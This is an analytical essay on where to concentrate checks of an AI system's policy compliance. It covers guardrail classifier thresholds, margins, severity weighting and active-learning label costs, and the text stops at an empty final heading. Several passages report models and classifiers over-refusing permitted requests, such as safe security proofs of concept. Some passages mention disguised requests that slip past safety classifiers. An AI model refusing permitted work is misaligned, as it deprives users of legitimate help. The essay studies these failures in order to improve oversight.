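# Concentrating checks near the edge of what an AI system may do

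## What does it mean to concentrate checks near the edge?

An AI system in use normally works under a policy, a set of rules written by a developer, employer or regulator to allow some behaviour and forbid the rest. The permitted region is the set of inputs, outputs or actions that the policy allows, and the policy edge is where the correct verdict changes from allowed to forbidden. A checker is whatever gives the verdict in practice, such as a person reading transcripts, a test, a proof procedure or a guardrail classifier (a separate model that scores requests or answers for harm and blocks those that score above a threshold).

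Checking takes time and money, so no developer can check everything carefully. An obvious proposal is to check most carefully where the verdict could go either way. Deciding whether a chatbot may give out a pancake recipe, for example, doesn't require a panel of experts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guardrail classifier from the company Astroware AI, follows this reasoning. It says that obviously harmful prompts are not the main difficulty and that the hardest cases in real use lie "near the policy boundary". Whether the proposal is sound depends on what "near" means, which is harder to define than it seems.

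### A sharp edge and a blurred one

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, spend up to $10,000. The edge of what the agent may do is sharp: a total of $10,000.00 is allowed, one cent more is forbidden, and two people with the receipts could not reasonably disagree. Working payment systems contain such limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, part of a protocol for purchases by AI agents, includes a budget rule that the amount requested plus the total already spent must not exceed the maximum. The user can approve such constraints in advance and then leave the agent to shop. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to do the validation, even where a language model handles the rest of a party's communication. How close a payment is to the edge depends on the total already spent as well as the payment's size. After $9,975 of spending, a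 $50 purchase is forbidden, while a first purchase of $6,000 is well within the limit.

The edge is blurred in computer security because the same help serves attackers and defenders. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, give the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could come from the owner's security team or from someone preparing a break-in. They also describe a series of increasingly risky requests about that codebase. The first asks for syntax errors and the second for vulnerabilities. Later, the user asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) for each one found, and finally for the model to find targets on the internet and run the exploits against them. Few people would forbid the first request or allow the last. The policy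 edge falls somewhere between, and Linder and colleagues point out that public work on refusal policies often leaves its position implicit.

Specialists also disagree about where the edge is. For *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 430 security tasks and had three security experts rate, on a four-step scale, how far a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real) would take an attacker towards a working attack. Two experts rating the same task chose the same step 52.5% of the time. They placed the task on the same side of the line between steps two and three 82.4% of the time, so they would have given opposite verdicts in more than one in six comparisons. Saebo and colleagues therefore report results for several lines instead of treating one as correct.

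The right verdict can also depend on who is asking. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, sorts security requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It holds that only context, meaning who does the work and under what authorisation, separates legitimate from harmful requests in the high-risk dual-use group. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) therefore offers verified security professionals three tiers of access with less blocking, so the same request can be permitted for one customer but not for another.

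### Score, threshold and margin

Many checkers produce a score before they produce a verdict. In *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026), an output receives a score t, which is higher when the output is more likely to be unsafe, and the filter blocks it when t ≥ τ. The threshold is τ, and the margin is the distance |t − τ|. If τ is 0.5, the filter blocks an answer scored 0.52 with a margin of 0.02 and an answer scored 0.97 with a margin of 0.47. Ball and Haupt describe classification close to the threshold as brittle, since a small error in the score can flip the decision.

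A checker can let a forbidden item through, which is a miss, or block an allowed one, which is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold τ removes some misses but adds some false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a score that better separates forbidden items from allowed ones.

It is easy to mistake a change in a checker's threshold for rejecting work for a loss of ability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports on language models that reviewed work accompanied by a trace of how it was done. The form of the trace made the models quicker to reject work but did not change their ability to detect errors. They were already catching the errors, so the additional rejections fell on correct work. Judged by accuracy alone, they would have looked less able. The remedy is to recalibrate how much evidence of an error they require before rejecting work, because a more capable reviewer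 would not fix the problem.

### Three edges that need not coincide

The policy edge says where the verdict ought to change and the checker's threshold is where it does change. Developers sometimes pull the two apart deliberately. When Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the accompanying security classifiers to block requests that it knew were probably benign, so that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests a "safety margin", and describes it as much larger than in any earlier launch. (The phrase refers to the gap between two edges. The margin of a single item, as defined above, is a different quantity.)

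The gap was even wider in biology, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow benign uses and retrained it. This moved the threshold towards the policy edge and, in Anthropic's own tests, cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Dual-use research in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked.

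Even a spending cap, whose limit is exact, can produce a gap. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of cases in which AI agents overran their budgets, explains that the price of a call to a language model is known only after the call, so a controller has to reserve a conservative estimate beforehand. Suppose an agent has spent $9,700 of its $10,000 and the next job could cost anything from $200 to $400. A cautious controller that reserves the full $400 will refuse the job. If the job would have cost $250, the refusal was a false alarm.

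The AI system also has a behaviour edge, the line where its conduct changes, for example from answering to refusing. This edge exists whether or not a separate checker stands behind the system. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured its distance from a fixed rule. They described a physical situation to a model, such as a very dry room, and asked whether using a given tool, such as a humidifier, would be wise. A formula scored how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal, on a scale from −3 to +3, and the correct answer was yes whenever the score exceeded zero. They fitted a curve to each model's rate of yes answers to find the score at which it crossed one half. Of the 21 models with a well-determined crossing point, 18 crossed above zero, meaning that they endorsed action less readily than the rule warranted. Two releases of one model, Mistral-Small-24B,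 fell on opposite sides of zero, at +2.18 and −1.10. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because in nine of the 21 models the observed rate never reached one half and the crossing point comes only from the fitted curve. Dong and colleagues rely only on sign and rank.

The behaviour edge also moves easily. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's words. Each model received the same safe and unsafe requests under every prompt, so the right verdict on each request stayed the same. Every model was more willing to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The models' ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones changed much less, and less consistently.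 The evidence is thinner for the three commercial models, whose refusal tests used only 28 to 30 requests.

Tests that home in on the behaviour edge will therefore find where a system's behaviour flips. Judging whether it flips in the right place requires checking that point against the policy.

### Where the wrong verdicts lie

Write y(x) = 1 if the policy forbids item x and y(x) = 0 if the policy allows it. The checker is wrong on exactly those items for which

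y(x) = 1 and t(x) < τ (a miss), or y(x) = 0 and t(x) ≥ τ (a false alarm).

On a map of all possible items, the policy edge and the checker's threshold are two borders. The checker's wrong verdicts are the items between them, which are on the forbidden side of one border and the allowed side of the other. These include any enclave that only one border marks off. This is true by definition for every checker, good or bad, and it does not yet show that the errors are close to either border.

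A checker's errors sit near its threshold only where its border runs close to the policy's. The clearest case is a checker that scores all items in the right order but has its threshold, τ, set slightly off. Some other cutoff, τ*, would then reproduce the policy exactly. Every wrong verdict has a score between τ and τ*, so no error can have a margin (the distance between its score and τ) greater than |τ − τ*|. If the score puts items in the wrong order, no such τ* exists and this bound no longer holds. For example, a ransomware request disguised well enough to score 0.03 against a threshold of 0.5 is a miss with a margin of 0.47. Such errors are gross errors if they do not become less likely as the margin grows.

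The results of Saebo and colleagues contain an example of each situation. Take the line between steps two and three of their scale as the policy edge. Of the benchmark's 1,290 requests, 587 are then safe: 430 requests to analyse a flaw and 157 for low-risk proofs of concept. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused every risky request. It also refused 162 safe ones, and 157 of those were the low-risk proofs of concept, all of them. In effect the system drew its line one stage too early, between explaining a flaw and demonstrating it, and nearly all its errors fell in the resulting gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 behaved quite differently. It refused 93.0% of the low-risk proofs of concept and only 75.8% of the high-risk ones. No shift of a single threshold repairs that, because the order itself is wrong. (For both models the provider's content filters produced nearly all the refusals, so these are mostly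 errors of a checker and only rarely of the model behind it.)

How often real guardrails make gross errors is a question for measurement; the definitions leave it open.

### What a check costs

"Effort" covers several resources, and concentration means something slightly different for each.

- Test cases. Saebo and colleagues ran ten models on all 1,290 requests, with a budget of up to five million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt. At that price it matters which requests go into the set.
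- Labels. The data behind *HaloGuard 1.0* comprise 1,259,451 records. For every harmful subcategory the developers generated benign counterparts that keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary and change the intent. Two nearly identical requests, one allowed and one forbidden, form a matched pair, and a matched pair places labels on both sides of the policy edge.
- Reviewers' time. Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals requires, by default, that people be able to review the safety flags that automated systems raise.
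- Computing. In a cascade, a cheap checker decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a stronger one. Ball and Haupt cite a working system in which a first classifier escalates only the conversations that it cannot classify with confidence.
- Proof. The budget rule is a line of arithmetic, and a proof that the code implements it correctly covers every amount at once, so there is nothing to concentrate. No comparable formula exists for whether an answer would help an attacker.

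Someone also has to find the items near the edge, which takes effort. *Penumbra* (2026), a study of compliance with regulatory obligations, defines a boundary example as one that a competent evaluator could reasonably judge either way. In a test on 77 compliant responses written at three levels of difficulty, an automated evaluator's own confidence did little to identify the borderline ones, averaging 0.935 on clear cases and 0.928 on borderline ones. Disagreement between two separately prompted evaluators worked better, rising from zero on clear cases to 9.1% on borderline ones. However, the sample is small, and the two evaluators still agreed on most of the borderline cases.

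### The claim in two strengths

The weak form of the claim is that one more check near the edge is more useful than one more check on an item picked at random. This can stop being true once the region near the edge has been checked enough, and it doesn't determine how to divide the whole budget of checks. The strong form is that almost all checks far from the edge can be dropped.

In an invented example, a guardrail classifier handles a million requests a day. About 1% of them fall in a narrow band around the threshold, where the classifier is wrong 20% of the time. Elsewhere it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

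| | Inside the band | Outside the band | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong verdicts | 2,000 | 990 | 2,990 |
| Chance that one check finds an error | 20% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If all errors do equal harm, a check inside the band is worth nearly 70 times as much as an average one, so the weak form holds easily. The strong form fails because abandoning the checks outside the band would leave 990 wrong verdicts a day untouched. That is a third of the total, and more than a third of the damage if mistakes far from the edge are more harmful. If the error rate outside the band fell to one in 100,000, about ten errors a day would remain there, and dropping those checks would begin to look reasonable unless those ten were very harmful. Reviewers who looked only inside the band would see the same 20% error rate in both situations, and could not tell which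 situation they were in.

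## Why would a mistake near the edge matter more than one elsewhere?

The main argument for concentrating checks near the edge is that a small error in a score can change a close decision but not a clear one. If the threshold for blocking an answer is 0.5, an error of 0.07 raises a score of 0.45 to 0.52, and the answer is blocked. The same error raises a score of 0.10 to only 0.17, and the answer is still allowed.

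### From an error in the score to a wrong verdict

As before, t is an item's score and τ the threshold. Let s be the score the item would get from a checker that made no errors, and assume for now that the policy forbids exactly the items with s ≥ τ. The verdict is then wrong only if s and t fall on opposite sides of τ, and in that case the gap between them covers both of their distances from the threshold:

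|t − s| = |t − τ| + |s − τ|.

An error changes the verdict only if it is at least as large as the margin, whether we measure the margin from the score the item got or the one it should have got. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) use the same inequality in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* to bound how many mistakes a trained classifier will make.

The damage also depends on how often an item turns up and on how much a wrong verdict costs:

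expected loss = Σ p(x) · q(x) · c(x).

The sum runs over all items x, where p(x) is how often the item occurs in real use (the operating distribution), q(x) is the chance that an error towards the threshold exceeds the margin, and c(x) is how bad the wrong verdict would be. The argument about close decisions concerns only q(x).

People who test products against legal limits have long reasoned this way. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), puts the chance of a wrong decision at up to 50% when a measurement falls right at the limit. When the measurement is two standard deviations inside the limit, the chance of wrongly accepting an item is at most 2.3%. In one of the guide's examples, a police radar's readings have a standard deviation of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, the police should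 wait for a reading of 107. At a reading of 101, the same method gives about a 31% chance that the driver had kept to the limit. The guide also covers the factor p: if a factory rarely makes items close to the limit, its inspectors have few chances to make a wrong decision.

Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, derives how quickly q, the chance of a wrong verdict, falls with distance from the threshold for a trained classifier. If the same kind of classifier is trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of examples, the score of any one item will vary between versions. If those scores roughly follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and their average is on the correct side of the threshold at a distance m from it, q is the area of the standard normal curve's tail beyond m/σ. That is 16% when the average is one standard deviation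 from the threshold, 2.3% at two and 0.003% at four.

### A million requests

Suppose a classifier handles a million requests and its score errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. For simplicity, assume each request's correct score lies at one of three distances from the threshold.

| Margin | Requests | Chance of a wrong verdict | Wrong verdicts | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
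| 0.05 (near) | 50,000 | 31% | 15,427 | 82% |
| 0.2 (middle) | 150,000 | 2.3% | 3,413 | 18% |
| 0.4 (far) | 800,000 | 0.003% | 25 | 0.1% |

The 5% of requests nearest the edge account for about four fifths of the errors. Halving the standard deviation in the near band alone would prevent about 7,500 wrong verdicts, while perfect scores in the far band would prevent 25.

The checker still needs to be accurate in the far band. If the standard deviation there doubled to 0.2, a margin of 0.4 would be only two standard deviations, and the far band would produce 18,200 errors, more than the near band. A modest loss of accuracy can undo the protection of a wide margin because the tail of a normal curve thins out so quickly.

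It is realistic to assume that most traffic falls in the far band, at least for some filters. Ball and Haupt scored the answers of four language models with a guardrail classifier whose threshold was 0.5. Before additional training, 99% or more of the answers to benign prompts scored below 0.1 or above 0.9. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions, the figure was still between 80% and 93%.

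### Errors that ignore the margin

The normal curve makes large errors very rare, but real checkers may make them more often. Suppose that one additional request in every thousand gets the wrong verdict, whatever its margin. These gross errors add 50 wrong verdicts to the near band, an increase of 0.3%, and 800 to the far band, which previously had 25. The far band's share of all errors rises from 0.1% to 4%, and nearly all of its errors are now ones that a wide margin does not prevent.

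One source of such errors appears in Friedman's formula, which gives a low chance of error only when the classifier's average score for an item is on the correct side of the threshold. Suppose a forbidden request should be blocked at 0.5 but scores 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, because its wording resembles that of harmless requests. Only 2.3% of the trained versions of the classifier will block it. If the standard deviation is halved, practically none will. A miss also becomes more likely as the average score moves further to the wrong side of the threshold. More training examples of the same kind, or an average over several similar classifiers, would mostly reduce the scatter rather than correct the average score.

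Training can produce such errors by rewarding shortcuts. A conventional guardrail classifier learns to predict a single word, safe or unsafe, so it can rely on any feature that separates the two groups of training examples. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed a request about credit card details to several classifiers a little at a time and recorded how the scores changed. In the conventional classifiers, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving it within the request could reverse the decision. They showed this with three versions of one request, which demonstrates a mechanism but not how common it is. Still, a score that jumps when one phrase appears has errors quite unlike the small, symmetrical ones in the table.

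Distance from the nominal edge can also be a poor guide to where mistakes occur. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), models predicted whether they would refuse requests at graded levels of harm. Claude Sonnet 4 mispredicted its own behaviour on 9.0% of the requests labelled borderline and 20.7% of those one level up, labelled likely harmful. The edge of the model's actual behaviour plausibly lay at the higher level, where it usually refused but occasionally complied, and this may explain why it made more mistakes there.

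The same experiment found that GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at the highest level of confidence. This doesn't refute the edge argument, because the figure mixes up p and q. If a model gives most of its predictions with full confidence, many of its errors will be confident ones even at a low error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 85.4% of its predictions at the top level and was right on 98.3% of them. About 15 of every thousand predictions it made were still wrong with no visible sign of doubt.

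The measurement guide avoids this difficulty by assuming that the item has a single measurable property with essentially one true value, and that whoever did the measuring has already corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. A radar gun nearly meets these conditions, but a classifier that has to recognise every harmful request in any language and disguise is much further from meeting them.

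### When some mistakes are worse than others

So far every wrong verdict has counted as equally harmful. Now suppose that a mistake in the far band does 100 times as much harm as one nearer the threshold. For example, the far mistakes might be missed requests for ransomware, and the near ones mildly risky explanations. The shares of the total loss then change as follows.

| Assumptions | Near | Middle | Far |
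|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, equal costs | 82% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Gross errors added | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| Far errors cost 100 times as much, no gross errors | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| Both changes | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Neither change alone overturns the edge argument. Severe mistakes add little to the total loss if they almost never happen, and gross errors account for little of it if they do no more harm than other errors. With both changes, four fifths of the loss falls in the band that developers would ignore if they followed the edge argument.

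The factor of 100 is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. With the gross errors included, the far band accounts for as much loss as the near band once a far mistake is about 19 times as harmful. Published weights are often smaller. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, gives errors that endanger life a weight of 10, fraud or financial loss 5, privacy 2 and friction in the service 1. A factor of 10 in the example would put 30% of the loss in the far band. The benchmark also shows why an average over all calls can be misleading. Two of the systems handled routine calls correctly, but on 70% and 67% of the calls that required a protective step, they did only what the caller literally asked for.

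Whether mistakes are more serious further from the threshold depends on what the score measures. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to give content a score from 0 to 100 that is meant to reflect its severity. A moderately strict platform blocks content that scores 40 or more, and the most extreme content should score at least 80. On this scale, failing to block content that belongs far above the threshold is worse by design, although extreme content gets through only if its score is wrong by at least 40 points. Other classifiers score how likely an item is to be unsafe. A crude insult might then score 0.99 and an ambiguous question about a pathogen 0.55, so the more dangerous item would be closer to the threshold.

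Weighting errors by severity can change the results of real tests in either direction. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) examines what share of questions about medical images a model could answer while keeping its error rate to 20%. When errors on moderately consequential questions counted three times as much as the rest, and errors on highly consequential ones nine times as much, that share roughly halved on one dataset and rose slightly on another. The effect depends on whether a system's mistakes fall on the consequential questions, which a plain error rate doesn't show.

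Severe events may also be too rare to measure well. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96% of recorded incidents with autonomous vehicles were negligible or minor. The monthly number of incidents showed no trend, while the severity-weighted total rose slightly (p = 0.078). This is weak evidence that incidents are becoming more severe, and stronger evidence would be hard to get from so few severe cases.

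The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss causes a loss of l₁ and a false alarm causes a loss of l₀, Friedman shows that the best rule is to block an item when its probability of being forbidden is at least l₀/(l₀ + l₁). With equal losses, this threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is 0.01, and a request with a 2% chance of being forbidden should be blocked. The same request is far below a threshold of 0.5, so some of the danger that seems far from an edge is close to one once the threshold reflects the loss from a miss.

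### When the truth itself is a coin toss

A result in classification theory seems to contradict the edge argument, because choosing the worse policy adds fewer errors near the edge than far from it. An AI system might receive 1,000 identical requests to scan a private codebase for vulnerabilities, with no clue in the text to who sent them. If 550 come from intruders and 450 from the owners, blocking them all produces 450 errors and allowing them all produces 550, so the worse policy adds only 100. If 990 come from intruders, blocking produces 10 errors and allowing produces 990, so the worse policy adds 980.

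Audibert and Tsybakov state the general rule. Let η(x) be the probability that item x is truly forbidden. The excess risk is the rate of errors beyond those that even the best possible rule would make, and it equals

average of |2η(x) − 1| over all items, counting only those where the verdict differs from the best one.

The weight |2η − 1| is 0.10 when η = 0.55 and 0.98 when η = 0.99, so by this measure a wrong verdict on the clear case counts almost ten times as much. At η = 0.5, a wrong verdict has zero weight.

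Friedman combines the two ideas in one equation. The error rate on an item is |2η − 1| times the chance of departing from the best verdict, plus an irreducible part that no checker working from the same information can remove. If a perfect score would equal η and the threshold is 0.5, the weight |2η − 1| is twice the margin, which is the distance from η to the threshold. The weight grows steadily with the margin, while the chance of a flipped verdict shrinks much faster. Their product is zero at the edge, peaks at a margin of about 0.075 when the score's standard deviation is 0.1, and then falls toward zero.

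For the million requests, with normal errors and mistakes weighted equally, this gives about 1,543 excess errors in the near band, 1,365 in the middle band and 20 in the far band. The near band's share drops from 82% to 53%. With gross errors added, the far band's share is 18%, compared with 4% in the earlier calculation, because departing from the best verdict now counts most where the truth is clear.

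A very narrow band around η = one half adds even less to the excess risk. Audibert and Tsybakov assume that the share of items with η within a distance δ of one half is at most C₀δ^α, where C₀ and α are constants that describe how crowded the region is. Each wrong verdict in that band adds at most 2δ to the excess risk, so the whole band adds at most 2C₀δ^(1+α), however bad the checker is. If α = 1, halving the width of the band cuts this limit to a quarter.

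The two results are consistent if we distinguish sharp edges from blurred ones. At a sharp edge, such as the $10,000 spending limit, η is 0 or 1 everywhere, so |2η − 1| is always 1. A wrong verdict there counts in full, and the original argument holds. At a blurred edge, η passes gradually through one half, and many of the verdicts that a benchmark counts as wrong matter little. *GLiGuard* (2026) gives an example from a guardrail classifier, whose developers inspected a subset of its errors by hand and attributed a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. They were judging their own system, which calls for some caution, but one would expect such disputes at a blurred edge.

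When an item is as likely to be forbidden as permitted (η = 0.5), allowing it and blocking it are equally good choices only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If they aren't, the weight of a mistake becomes (l₀ + l₁) · |η − l₀/(l₀ + l₁)|, where l₀ is the loss from a false alarm and l₁ is the loss from a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (l₀ = 1, l₁ = 9), allowing the item has an expected loss of 4.5 and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.5, so the wrong choice adds 4 to the expected loss.

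### What a check is worth

Ball and Haupt prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a system with a filter does worst on outputs that score exactly at the threshold. They assume that as the score rises, blocking becomes no less useful and letting an output through becomes no more useful, and that the two are equally good at the threshold. Switching the verdict there gains nothing, because both options are equally poor, but learning whether the output is really harmful would help a great deal.

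The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out a theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, on when it pays to learn more before deciding. Without a check, one chooses the single option with the best average result over everything the check might have shown. With a check, one chooses the best option for each result separately. The second procedure can never have a worse expected outcome, and it has a better one only if some possible result would change the decision. The theorem assumes that the information is free, that the decision-maker will use it sensibly, and that the check leaves the item as it was. (Skyrms illustrates the last condition with an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it.)

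A check is worth making only if its expected gain exceeds what it costs. For a check that always reveals the truth, the gain is the smaller of l₁η and l₀(1 − η). When l₁ = l₀ = 1, this is 0.45 at η = 0.55 and 0.01 at η = 0.99. Excess risk ranked these two cases in the opposite order. A perfect check is most valuable when either verdict is equally likely to be right, provided that there is a fact to discover, such as who sent the request. If the uncertainty comes from experts who disagree about where the policy edge should be, another opinion settles little, and the money would be better spent on clarifying the policy.

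Imperfect checks are useful on fewer requests. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time on both forbidden and allowed requests, and a request has a 1% chance of being forbidden. If the reviewer flags it, that chance rises to only about 8%. If wrongly allowing a request is as bad as wrongly blocking one, the best decision is still to allow it, so the review could not have changed the outcome. For this reviewer, only requests with between a 10% and 90% chance of being forbidden are worth reviewing.

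That range depends on how severe the harm would be. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01 and the same flag is a good reason to block. The review now cuts the expected loss from the request from 0.99 to about 0.20. Checking an apparently clear item can therefore be worthwhile if the possible harm is large enough.

Whether a better instrument is worth buying also depends on the cost of the mistakes it would prevent. In one of the measurement guide's examples, cutting measurement uncertainty to a fifth reduces the risk of accepting a bad item from about 0.1% to 0.04%, and the risk of rejecting a good one from 1.5% to 0.07%.

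In the version of the million requests with both gross errors and severe far mistakes, the far band accounts for 81% of the loss, but it also contains 16 times as many requests as the near band. A perfect check on one random request would save about 0.31 units of loss in the near band and 0.10 in the far band. The next check is therefore still more useful near the edge, even though most of the loss occurs elsewhere. Anyone dividing an audit between the bands has to consider both the total loss in each band and the loss each check would save.

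These calculations require the true probabilities, but a developer usually has only the checker's estimates. A checker might assign a probability of 0.0001 to a disguised ransomware request. If a miss counts as a loss of 99, the estimated gain from a review is about 0.01, so a rule that refers only uncertain cases to review would let the request through. If the true probability is 0.9, the expected gain is actually about 89.

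## How much checking can be saved, and when is the edge alone enough?

The calculations so far assumed that someone already knows where the edge is. A developer often has to find it by paying for labels, which are correct verdicts on individual items. Active learning means choosing which items to have labelled instead of labelling a random sample. In the best case, this cuts the number of labels from thousands to ten, but that depends on assumptions that may not hold for language models.

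### One cut-off on a line

Suppose an auditor wants to find the amount at which a payment system starts refusing purchases, knowing only that it lies between $0 and $10,000. The auditor first tries a purchase of $5,000. If the system accepts it, the limit is higher and the auditor tries $7,500 next. If the system refuses, the auditor tries $2,500. Each trial halves the range, so 10 trials divide it by 2^10 = 1,024, which locates the limit to within $10, and 20 trials locate it to within a cent.

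Random trials take far longer. Suppose the auditor tries n random amounts and takes the smallest refused one as the limit. This estimate is off by more than a thousandth of the range only if no trial landed in the thousandth just above the true limit, which has probability (1 − 0.001)^n. Getting that down to 5% takes about 3,000 trials. In general, to reach an error rate of ε, binary search needs about log₂(1/ε) labels and random sampling needs some multiple of 1/ε. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the comparison for a finer target, where binary search needs about 20 labels instead of a million.

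Binary search tests only where the edge could still be. It can skip the rest because we already know that a system that refuses one amount also refuses every larger amount. The saving applies only to labels. The learner in Dasgupta's account still collects about 1/ε unlabelled items, then picks a few of them to label. That suits AI developers, who tend to have plenty of transcripts and few experts to judge them.

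### From a cut-off to a plane

A verdict usually depends on more than one number. Suppose each item is a point described by d numbers, and a flat surface (a line if d is 2, a plane if d is 3) separates the allowed items from the forbidden ones. In *Margin Based Active Learning* (2007), Balcan, Broder and Zhang start with a rough guess at this surface, label only the items in a thin band around that guess, fit a better surface to those labels and repeat with a thinner band.

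The band works because the guess and the correct surface give different verdicts only on items near the guess. If all items lie on a sphere of radius 1 and the guess is tilted from the correct surface by an angle α, those items are within sin α of the guess, or about 0.1 on either side for a tilt of 6 degrees. Labels from outside the band would only confirm the guess's verdicts. Each round roughly halves the remaining error, so the number of rounds needed to reach error ε grows with log(1/ε).

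This argument assumes that the surface passes through the centre of the data, so that allowed and forbidden items are equally common, and that the items are spread evenly around the sphere. It also assumes that the labels are either perfect or noisy only in a limited way, with few items having almost even odds of being forbidden. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that about d · log(1/ε) labels are enough under these conditions, compared with d/ε for random sampling. With d = 20 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring constants, that is about 200 labels instead of 20,000.

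Hanneke (2007), in *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning*, provides a measure that also applies to edges of other shapes. Take the distance between two classifiers to be the share of items on which their verdicts differ. Now gather every candidate classifier within a distance r of the best one, and find the items on which at least two of these candidates disagree. The disagreement coefficient is

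θ = the largest value, over all r, of (share of items in the region of disagreement) / r.

For a cut-off on a line, the candidates within r = 1% of the best are those shifted by up to 1% of the items in either direction. They disagree on 2% of items, so θ = 2. A learner that gets labels only for items on which the surviving candidates disagree would then need labels for one new item in 50. If the labels are perfect and the correct classifier is among the candidates, this learner needs about θ · d · log(1/ε) labels, where d now stands for the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of candidates is. The approach assumes that candidates that are nearly right disagree only in a small part of the input space. If θ is very large, they can disagree almost anywhere, and the learner needs labels for almost everything.

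Even in favourable cases, concentration doesn't help at the start. Dasgupta simulated a problem with ten input numbers in which the best flat surface still made 5% errors. At first the active learner did no better than random sampling, until both had a classifier with about 8% errors. After 50 labels the active learner reached a level that random sampling would reach only after about 500. So the whole benefit came in the last three percentage points, once the learner had a fair idea of where the edge was. (The simulation also set one parameter using the true answer, which a real learner cannot do.)

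### A small region that nobody knows about

Suppose the payment system has a bug and accepts purchases between $62,000 and $62,100. Binary search around the $10,000 limit will never reveal it. An auditor checking amounts up to $100,000 would have to pick one within that $100 band, which is a thousandth of the range.

Dasgupta proves in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that no way of choosing which items to label avoids this. Divide a line into 1,000 equally likely stretches, and suppose that at most one, which could be any of them, is forbidden. A label from an allowed stretch rules out only that stretch. To have an even chance of finding a forbidden stretch, a tester has to try about 500 of them. In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε, where ε is the share of items in the hidden region, even with an unlimited supply of unlabelled items. The disagreement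 coefficient reflects the same difficulty, since it is at least one divided by the region's share, or 1,000 here.

Almost all the checking goes into finding the first example inside the region. From there, the tester can run one binary search to the left and another to the right, and 20 labels on each side locate the two ends to within a millionth of the line's length. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) studies a learner that can also ask for an example its current candidate rules get wrong, and finds that on such problems this can be exponentially more powerful than using labels alone. For a deployed AI system, a user's complaint or a published attack could provide the example.

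Several regions can be found with few labels if none of them is tiny. When two neighbouring labelled points have opposite verdicts, the procedure in *MaxiMin Active Learning in Overparameterized Model Classes* (2019) bisects the gap between them until it finds the edge. Otherwise it labels the middle of the largest gap it has not yet explored. With ten cut-offs spaced roughly equally among 1,000 points, bisection takes about 100 labels and exploration a few dozen at most. Exploration takes so few labels only because every region covers about a tenth of the line.

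In many dimensions, even the first forbidden example may be of little help. Diakonikolas and colleagues consider a flat surface that is off-centre, so that only a share p of items is forbidden. Random points in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so one forbidden item reveals little about the direction in which to look for the next. The learner needs to find roughly d forbidden items, where d is the number of dimensions, and each takes about 1/p labels. With p = 0.001 and d = 100, that is about 100,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is hardly better than random sampling. A learner that picks from a pool of existing items can avoid this only if the pool is exponentially large in d.

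Testers of AI systems have an advantage here because they can write their own inputs. In the setting of Diakonikolas and colleagues, constructing items reduces the number of labels needed from about d/p to about 1/p + d, again ignoring logarithms. If the tester already has a few forbidden examples, the 1/p term disappears. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows a similar gap in two dimensions, where learning a straight edge takes about log(1/ε) labels with constructed items and about 1/ε without them.

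To see why, suppose all the existing items lie on a circle. A line can cut off any small arc, and a tester who may use only those items has to hunt for the arc. Points well outside the circle are more informative, because the same line divides the space there almost in half and the tester can bisect. Isolated stretches on a line have no comparable outside points, and Wang and Dughmi show that they still take about 1/ε labels, even with constructed items. Diakonikolas and colleagues also warn that a search far outside the normal data breaks down under even a tiny amount of noise. For a language model, the equivalent of such distant points would be text that no user would send, and the system's verdict on it might reveal nothing about ordinary requests.

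### What noisy labels cost

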